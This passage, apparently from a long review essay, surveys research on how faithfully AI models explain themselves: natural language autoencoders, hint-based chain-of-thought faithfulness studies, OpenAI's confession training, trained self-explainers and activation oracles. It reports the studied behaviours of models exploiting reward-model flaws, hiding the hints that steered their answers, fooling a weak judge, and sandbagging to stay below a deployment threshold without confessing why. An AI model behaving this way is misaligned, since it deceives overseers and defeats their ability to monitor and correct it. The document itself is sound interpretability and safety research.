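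Descriptions also led the researchers to the causes of two other odd behaviours. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, and later found such examples.

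In the other case, they secretly altered a calculation tool so that it returned 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account.

### Thoughts of being tested

Anthropic also uses these descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

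This measure rose when the researchers pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The researchers therefore advise using it only for comparisons, not as an estimate of how strongly a model believes anything.

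They also had language model agents audit a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The first stage of that training included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws. The agents had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting them. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing Haiku's training data, but features from a sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool, did not reliably help.

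This is useful for an auditor, but the verbalizer was a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. Its mention of the study could have come from those weights instead of from an activation.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide better evidence against that kind of explanation. They used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, and verbalizers trained only on the original versions of those models. They gave the same prompt to three models with different secret words. At positions in that prompt, the descriptions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same, the difference must have come from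 the activations.

The descriptions do contain information from inside the model, but they also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description may name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims about the theme were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description also hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

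They also tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld accept much of this evidence but object to treating a good reconstruction as a reason to believe the explanation. They distinguish between an identifying clause, which picks out an activation, and a characterizing clause, which describes what the activation does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the verbalizer's output also includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If naming the words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about bad news adds nothing to the score. Replacing it with a claim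 that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

The loan program shows why this matters for finding operative reasons. The man's activation is (1, 1), meaning high debts and a marked-down postcode, and the program refuses him because of the postcode. Suppose a reconstructor uses only the facts about debts and postcodes in a description.

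| Description | Reconstruction | Error | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debts and a marked-down postcode | (1, 1) | 0 | none |
| High debts and a marked-down postcode, so refuse because of the postcode | (1, 1) | 0 | correct |
| High debts and a marked-down postcode, so refuse because of the debts | (1, 1) | 0 | wrong |

The reason depends on how the later layers use the activation. In the earlier notation, the decision is d = h(z), but the score compares z with ẑ without using h. If a programmer switched the program from the postcode rule to a rule based only on debts, the correct reason would change, but the activation and all three scores would stay the same. In a real model, an activation may already contain information about the coming answer, as at the line break in the couplet, and a description that mentions the answer can then help the reconstructor. But the score still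 doesn't measure whether that information affects what the model does.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rhyme experiment doesn't answer this objection, even though editing the description changed the model's behaviour. They say the edited word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and only the later test on the model showed what that activation did. The original description would have scored just as well if it had identified the same activation but misdescribed its effect. They also point out that the experiment with even numbers doesn't show that Opus believed it would be rewarded. The state could represent the instructions in the prompt, or just a tendency towards a certain kind of answer.

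They are right that the interventions, not the reconstruction score, provide the support here, but the interventions support more than identification. If the description is right, changing "reward" to "penalty" should make Opus choose odd numbers more often, and it did. A description that got the direction of the incentive wrong would have led to the opposite prediction.

Both sides accept this kind of test. Šekrst and Geld propose editing a characterizing clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, readers should treat the clause as unverified. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) combine similar tests for short phrases. They score a phrase such as "black hole"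 by how closely its representation agrees with an activation, then swap that representation for another concept's. The swaps moved the models' answers towards those associated with the new concept.

The disagreement is more serious when nobody has an independent way to check a description. Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiments on whether models suspect they are being tested show only that some state differs between evaluations and ordinary use. That state could represent artificial-sounding prompts or a familiar benchmark format, which would also change when a prompt is made more realistic. Auditors most want to know about hidden aims and deception, but for these they may have no training documents to search and no agreed behaviour to predict. The advice to treat a description as a hypothesis is sound, but in such cases auditors may be unable to confirm or reject it.

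### Trademark or copyright

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well reconstruction separates a true description from a slightly false one. The test used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, and activations recorded as Qwen processed conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. For each activation, Denamganaï took the verbalizer's description as the true one and compared it with several alternatives. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and the test selected the description whose activation was closest in direction to the real one.

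Some alternatives described activations from other conversations. Others were rivals, in which another language model had changed one claim but kept nearly all the wording. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance.

| Alternative | How often the true account won |
|---|---|
| Account of another activation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
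| Rival with one claim changed | 60.2% (n = 35, standard error 6.7%) |
| Same account with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9%, depending on the method |

Guessing would give 50%, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the rivals (47.1% to 72.8%), so even their result could be chance. An account can therefore identify its activation almost perfectly while the reconstructor barely detects that one of its claims is false.

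This is possible because the reconstruction from the true account was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but mostly sideways, so the error hardly grew. Similarly, someone who stands 14 metres from a tree and steps one metre sideways is still about 14 metres from the tree. On average, a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the true paraphrase scored worse than the false account.

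The rivals might instead have lost because a model from outside the pair had written the changes. To check this, Denamganaï had the same outside model rewrite accounts without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another activation's account did, so unfamiliar wording explains little of the result. Denamganaï had also preregistered a prediction that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps, but they were somewhat easier, which suggests that the reconstructor picks up a weak signal of truth.

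This is a single-author draft about one autoencoder, and the 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations. The test also assumes that the original accounts are true, although verbalizers often make false claims. If half of the changed claims were already false in the original, and the original won half of those comparisons by luck, an overall result of 60.2% would mean that the original won about 70% of the comparisons in which its claim was true, which is still weak.

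The reconstructor also stands in for a human reader. Denamganaï considers it a generous stand-in, because it trained with the verbalizer and its accounts are compared with the real activation, which a person never sees. But a person could read the conversation and immediately notice that the user had asked about trademarks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what the reconstruction score rewards than about what would fool an auditor. Every rival was also false about the conversation, rather than about what the model was planning or why it answered as it did. The reconstructor might do better or worse on claims of that kind, but researchers would need to know the model's actual plans to test this.

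### A reward for accurate claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests for Qwen3-8B with known answers. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) They first asked whether descriptions of the model's activations could reveal things it couldn't report, such as the native language of an essay's author. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text, which supports the claim that descriptions can make hidden knowledge available.

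Another of their tests comes closer to checking for an operative reason. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, then a final question with the square next to a wrong one. The square had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then tried to distinguish these cases using a description of the activation at the last square. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had run a similar test, but they asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

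The judge's performance improved only during the first 100 rounds of training, although reconstruction kept improving after that. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier positions didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That would make sense, because a single run doesn't include the decisions that other states would have led to.

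On other tests, more training made the descriptions less useful for dating old prose and less likely to mention a suitable technique for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without written working. The maths result needs care because the judge checked only whether a technique was a plausible way to reach the answer, not whether Qwen had used it. Still, Bazzani and Mossing think longer training may replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor.

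A verbalizer could get most of a high score by quoting the text the model had just read. A version that received activations from 12 positions in a row quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version, and its FVE was about 0.8. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, still reached 0.64.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a factuality reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and several possible continuations, then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The verbalizer's reward, leaving out the penalty for drift, became

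−‖z − ẑ‖² + β(s − 5)/4

with β = 0.0213. An accuracy score of 5 changes nothing, a 9 adds the full β and a 1 subtracts it. When the researchers used this reward for only the last 50 rounds, after 500 without it, claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The descriptions became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but there was no other clear loss.

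The verbalizer trained with the reward throughout made fewer false claims, mainly by being vague. Given a text announcing an event run by Cornell's Korean language programme, the ordinary verbalizer placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting". The judge's instructions discourage empty statements, but being vague was evidently still an easier way to avoid mistakes than getting the details right.

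Under those instructions, the judge also neither adds nor subtracts points for claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. This rule is reasonable for a judge that reads only text, but a description could correctly identify Cornell and give an invented reason for the model's next word without losing points. A reader who checked the part about Cornell might then trust the reason more, although no part of the reward had tested it.

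## Reasoning written out before the answer

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this text, called a chain of thought, may help to produce the answer. A verbalizer, by contrast, describes an activation that already exists, and a commentator describes a move that the engine has already played. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and people often treat these as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also regarded them as a way to interpret the model.

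### How the text feeds back into the model

A language model chooses each new token on the basis of all the tokens before it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's question, M is one forward pass of the model, and ⊕ appends the new token to the text. A single pass can do only a limited amount of computation. If a problem needs more, the model can write down partial results and use them in later passes.

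Levy and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. The comparison is a little too strict. You would lose any calculation you hadn't written down, but a language model can draw on its activations at earlier tokens, so some intermediate results may affect the answer without appearing in words.

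Reasoning written out before an answer can be used to produce the answer, or it can merely accompany it. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 23 and writes that 47 × 20 is 940, that 47 × 3 is 141, and that the total is 1,081. The model may have got 1,081 by adding the two products it had written. Or it may have got 1,081 some other way, perhaps because the answer was in the question.

To find out which, a researcher can change 141 to 151 and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written numbers, it will answer 1,091. If it still answers 1,081, it may have had the answer already, though it may also have corrected the mistake. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023, by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or adding mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

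### Stored state

Even when the text carries the computation, it may not explain it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which come up in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to get the next number is to multiply the list so far by its own reverse, entry by entry, and add up the results:

1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

A program that works this way needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42. But that list would be an odd explanation of how the program got 42, because it leaves out the multiplying and adding.

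Another program could write the same list using a different rule. The sixth number, 42, is also 14 · (4·5 − 2)/(5 + 1) = 14 · 3, which uses only the number before it. To tell the programs apart, we can change the 5 in the list to a 6. The first program then gives 44 as the sixth number, while the second still gives 42.

The entries may not mean what they seem to mean either. A third program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 before using it, so its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Levy and colleagues suspect that language models use far more intricate encodings. They recommend treating reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, which researchers have to decode, rather than as a narrative they can just read.

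This is a good argument against assuming that the text explains the answer, but it doesn't show that the text never does. A language model learned to use words from human writing, so "141" in its working probably stands for 141. Levy and colleagues say that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the evidence they review mostly shows that the tokens are not a reliable one. They leave open whether language could be both stored state and a faithful explanation.

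### Hints that change the answer

Much of that evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Their hints included attributing an answer to an authority and giving the models examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

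A critic's essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of comparing a model's answers with and without a hint. If the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is approximately the same in both cases, so if the answer changes, something other than the reasoning must have changed it. The weak point is the assumption that the reasoning stays approximately the same, because a hint can affect what a model writes without appearing in the text.

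In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried further outcome-based training, which rewards the model only for its final answer. The rate of mentions rose modestly, then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints to get more reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

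For *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. A model could also switch by chance, although Young used settings that reduce randomness. One kind of hint only reordered the options, so it added no words for the model to mention. The other five changed 10,276 answers.

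Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning and judged that it relied on the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the model itself may have changed.

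The measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on how the cases are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) also put the same 10,276 cases through a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to three other language models. The full procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and the phrase search alone gave 74.4%.

| What the hint claimed | Phrase search and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
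|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, the phrase search and three judges accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted. A model might write "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argue for C. This mentions the hint but denies that it was a reason for the answer. The choice of judge can also change how models rank, and Qwen3.5-27B came first under one procedure and seventh under the other. Young concludes that researchers can't meaningfully compare rates from studies that used different classifiers,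 so the higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 is not evidence that it became more faithful.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that users read. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a short answer would normally leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer may see a sensible justification that doesn't mention the hint.

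### Leaving out a reason

An explanation that omits a hint may still report the rest of the computation accurately. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short account must leave things out, and that researchers using hint experiments can mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one.

One test used many sampled responses to each question to calculate the probability that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this probability reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for two other small models. With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, increasing k made little difference to the probability for any of the three models.

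Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, but even a low rate of mentions can produce a high figure. If each response independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user who gets one response would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their other main test deals more directly with the two roles of written reasoning. They measured how much a hint affected the answer directly, and how much it did so by changing the reasoning. If x is the original question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the original reasoning and cₕ the reasoning written after the hint, then

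direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. The researchers averaged both effects over many questions. In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Removing the hint but using the new reasoning gives 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.50.

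With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three small models on all three datasets, even in reasoning that they classified as not mentioning the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which gave the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. The language model that looked for mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only text without the hint's words, and their findings held.

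If these results are right, the written reasoning can be an operative reason for the answer and still hide another one. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write a one-sided case for C, and that case may lead it to answer C. Someone trying to correct the answer would examine the argument, even though removing the professor's opinion from the question would have changed both the argument and the answer.

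### Clues that a model has to work out

Most of these hints are very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can use it without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested what happens when using the hint takes some work. METR used maths questions with whole-number answers, so that the models could not get them right by picking an option, and kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

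The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, in a software update, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another hid it in an email containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. For each clue, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer when it had to respond immediately. They counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if this probability was 1% or less.

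METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and they weren't certain about those.

This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. The reasoning passes if it shows every major step in working out the clue or acknowledges using the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is. This passes because the reasoning shows the arithmetic, although the dream is a false account of where the numbers came from. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

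Difficult tasks therefore tend to force a model to write out intermediate results, but they don't force it to give its reason for using them. A model has the least need to write about the influences it can use most easily. A loan program that had to write out a long calculation of what a man could afford would probably show the calculation, but it could still mark him down for his postcode in a single pass and never mention it.

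METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect clue use from the question, the reasoning and the answer, without being shown the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clues were simple enough to use immediately. An auditor can evidently learn a lot from reasoning that leaves out the model's reason, for example by noticing that a correct answer appears without enough work to support it.

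The detector's usefulness depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If 100 of 100,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but would also flag nearly 3,800 of the other runs. METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

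### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, describes chains of thought as shaped only by what is useful for the model's original task. If the reasoning is informative because the model needs it for the task, rewarding it for how it reads could make it less informative. Penalising a chain of thought for its content can change the text without changing the model's behaviour.

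OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. It also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that the model's behaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct reward for making it look good, but doesn't reward keeping it informative. As Levy and colleagues point out, when training scores only the final answer, the reasoning can take any form that helps produce that answer.

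### A separate reward for confessing

Another approach is to leave the chain of thought alone and train the model to write an honest report afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a new instruction to list everything the answer should have done, assess whether it did each of these things, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements. OpenAI calls this report a confession.

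A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated. With the two rewards separate, the essay program no longer has an incentive to copy essays just to disclose the copying.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. The share of violations it failed to confess would then be 8.8% if it broke instructions in half of cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

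The judge relies on evidence such as the instructions and the text of the answer, because it has no list of correct verdicts. In one case, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. It then wrote in its confession that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words, which a judge can check by counting.

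OpenAI deliberately used a weaker judge on tasks like this one. Over training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. Barak and colleagues explain that if a false confession fools the judge, say, 50% of the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. Admitting to a false word count is easy, and the judge can confirm the error once the model has pointed it out.

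The comparison can favour dishonesty when the judge would never have noticed the problem. Suppose a model deliberately gives a subtly wrong answer to a hard question. If its confession leaves this out, the judge sees nothing wrong and passes it 99% of the time. A true but complicated admission passes only 95% of the time, because the judge sometimes fails to follow it. The omission therefore gets more reward, as the theorems about learnable mistakes would predict. Developers could give the judge more computing time or heavily penalise the omissions it discovers, but both remedies work only if the judge discovers some.

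Confessions also mainly describe what the model did, and say less about why. In follow-up tests, Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below the limit. These confessions fail to report the reason the model acted on, though Barak and colleagues call them borderline cases.

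The researchers also gave confessions to a model whose task was to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases it did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues don't find this surprising, because confessions are about wrongdoing, and being influenced by a hint may not break any instruction. They add that a model might answer honestly only about the things developers know to ask about.

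Training a model to confess changes the same weights that it uses for its answers, so the training could also affect how the model behaves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Developers put the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switch it off while the model writes its main answer, so the reporter's training can't change that answer. But a judge that can't identify the real reason for an answer also can't tell whether the adapter's report gives that reason.

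Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much a confessing model benefits from access to its activations from the original answer. They propose comparing the model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about answers another model wrote, much like the test with inserted chess moves.

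## Explanations trained on measurements of the network's internals

A judge who reads a model's confession can count the words in the letter it wrote, but can't see why the model wrote it that way. Developers can use an intervention to find what made the difference, then use the result as the correct answer when they train a network to explain. The postcode made the difference in the loan program, so they would train the explainer to name it, even if a loan officer would have given another reason.

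### Three questions with measured answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models in this way. They call the network under study the target, M, and the network that explains it the explainer. For each question q, a separate procedure T works out the correct explanation:

E = T(M, q)

Training then makes the words of E more likely when the explainer receives q. Nobody rates how convincing the explanations are.

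The first kind of question is about what text activates a feature of the target. The correct answers are automatically generated labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer is "city names". The explainer receives the feature itself as a list of numbers, placed where a word would normally go.

The second kind of explanation describes how an intervention would change the output. Given "Paris is the capital of", the target continues with "France". The researchers run the target again on "Rome is the capital of", take the activation at one token and insert it into the Paris run. If the target now answers "Italy", the correct explanation is that the output changes to Italy. They inserted an average activation into a quarter of the layers at once, so that the answer would change often enough to learn from.

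The third kind uses hints, as in the chain-of-thought experiments. The explainer has to predict whether removing a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer, and if so, to what.

The last two procedures test what made a difference to a decision, which is necessary for finding the operative reason. The feature labels don't test this, and if a label names only a correlate of what a neuron responds to, such as "prices" for the dollar-sign neuron, the explainer will learn the same mistake.

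However, the explainer did not copy every fault in its training data. The researchers scored descriptions by how well they predicted a feature's activity. On new features, descriptions from Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain itself, averaged 45.1 out of 100, while the Neuronpedia labels for the same features averaged 43.3. Random errors in the labels would produce this gap, since an explainer can't learn them, just as the evaluation simulator couldn't learn the annotators' random mistakes. The researchers also examined 100 descriptions that a language-model judge had marked as completely wrong, and attributed only 27% to the explainer and most of the rest to bad labels, inconsistent judging or features that were rarely active.

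Training the explainer took tens of thousands of examples. It had already reached 71% of its final performance with 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of those available.

### A model explaining itself or another model

Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own computation, meaning it can learn to explain that computation better than another model can. When models described whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a harder test than describing new features, Llama 3.1 8B's own descriptions scored 49.7. Descriptions from Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from another developer, scored 21.1, and those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 12.6.

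But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 49.3, not significantly different from the target's own score. The larger Llama improved to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a conversion from the target's activations to its own. A model apparently explains a target well when the two represent things in similar ways. This usually favors the target itself, but a closely related model can do nearly as well.

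The next table shows how often the explainers predicted the full result of an intervention correctly, including the new answer if there was one.

| What the researchers changed | Model they changed it in | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Itself, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An activation | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| An activation | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
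| The hint | Qwen | 62.7% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| The hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% | 21.0% |

When the change was to an activation, each model predicted the effect on itself better than the other model did. It isn't clear how much of this came from reading the activation. Qwen still scored 59.9% at predicting effects on itself when the researchers left the activation out of its input, more than Llama scored with it. The explainer also had the sentence and a copy of the target's weights, which may have been enough for most of the predictions.

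With hints, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, which contradicts the hypothesis as the researchers first state it. They point out that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. This can't be because one model was easier to explain, since both explainers would then have done better on that model. So a model has some advantage in explaining itself, but a more capable model can still explain it better.

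The change in Qwen matters more for training. Researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer to about half of them. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 0.4% of the time, so it almost always denied the hint's influence. Training rewards the explainer for correctly stating whether the hint made the difference, so it rewards admitting the hint's influence when there was one.

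The researchers train a copy of the target and leave the target unchanged, so the copy explains the model it was before training. This avoids the problem with the loan program that changed its decisions while learning to explain them. Li, Guo and colleagues also suggest the reverse, training a model to behave as its explanations describe.

### Preferences with known weights

Researchers can also choose a model's reasons in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in ceiling height, natural light and three other attributes. Every attribute got a random weight ω between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher value of

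ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where each o is the option's score on one attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

They then used a further 5,000 choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. These correlated closely with the assigned weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on example choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense about flats.

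In the second stage, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, this means the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the learned weights, up from 29%. The training used the assigned weights as correct answers, although the models had learned slightly different ones. Plunkett and colleagues chose the assigned weights because a model might drift from them towards common sense, and they didn't want to reward it just for reporting that drift.

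As with the house-price models, the reason for a particular choice depends on the options as well as the weights. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and 30 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these features. The first scores 0.2 higher on light, which is worth 16 points, and the second scores 0.9 higher on ceiling height, which is worth 27. He takes the second flat because of its ceilings, although he cares more about light. If the model reported a weight of 15 for ceiling height, we would calculate 13.5 points and expect him to take the first flat. Even a fairly accurate report can therefore give the wrong reason for a close decision.

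Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not taught. When a model chose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, it used whatever preferences it already associated with him. Training on the invented weights raised the correlation for these choices from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the best evidence here that training on measured reasons can improve reports about reasons the training did not cover.

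The result is harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because common sense predicts well the preferences that a model picked up from ordinary text. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale, for example when to give a negative weight. Both sets of choices involved only weighing a few attributes, and the researchers did not test whether the training helps with other kinds of decision.

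They also don't claim that the models introspect. As with the models that chose risky lotteries, the fine-tuning might have shaped the choices and the self-descriptions separately. In that case, the reports would be accurate for now, but later training might change the choices without changing the reports.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. Unlike the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder, it answers a particular question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a row of question marks in the prompt as placeholders, followed by the question. At each placeholder they changed the oracle's own activation h to

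h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

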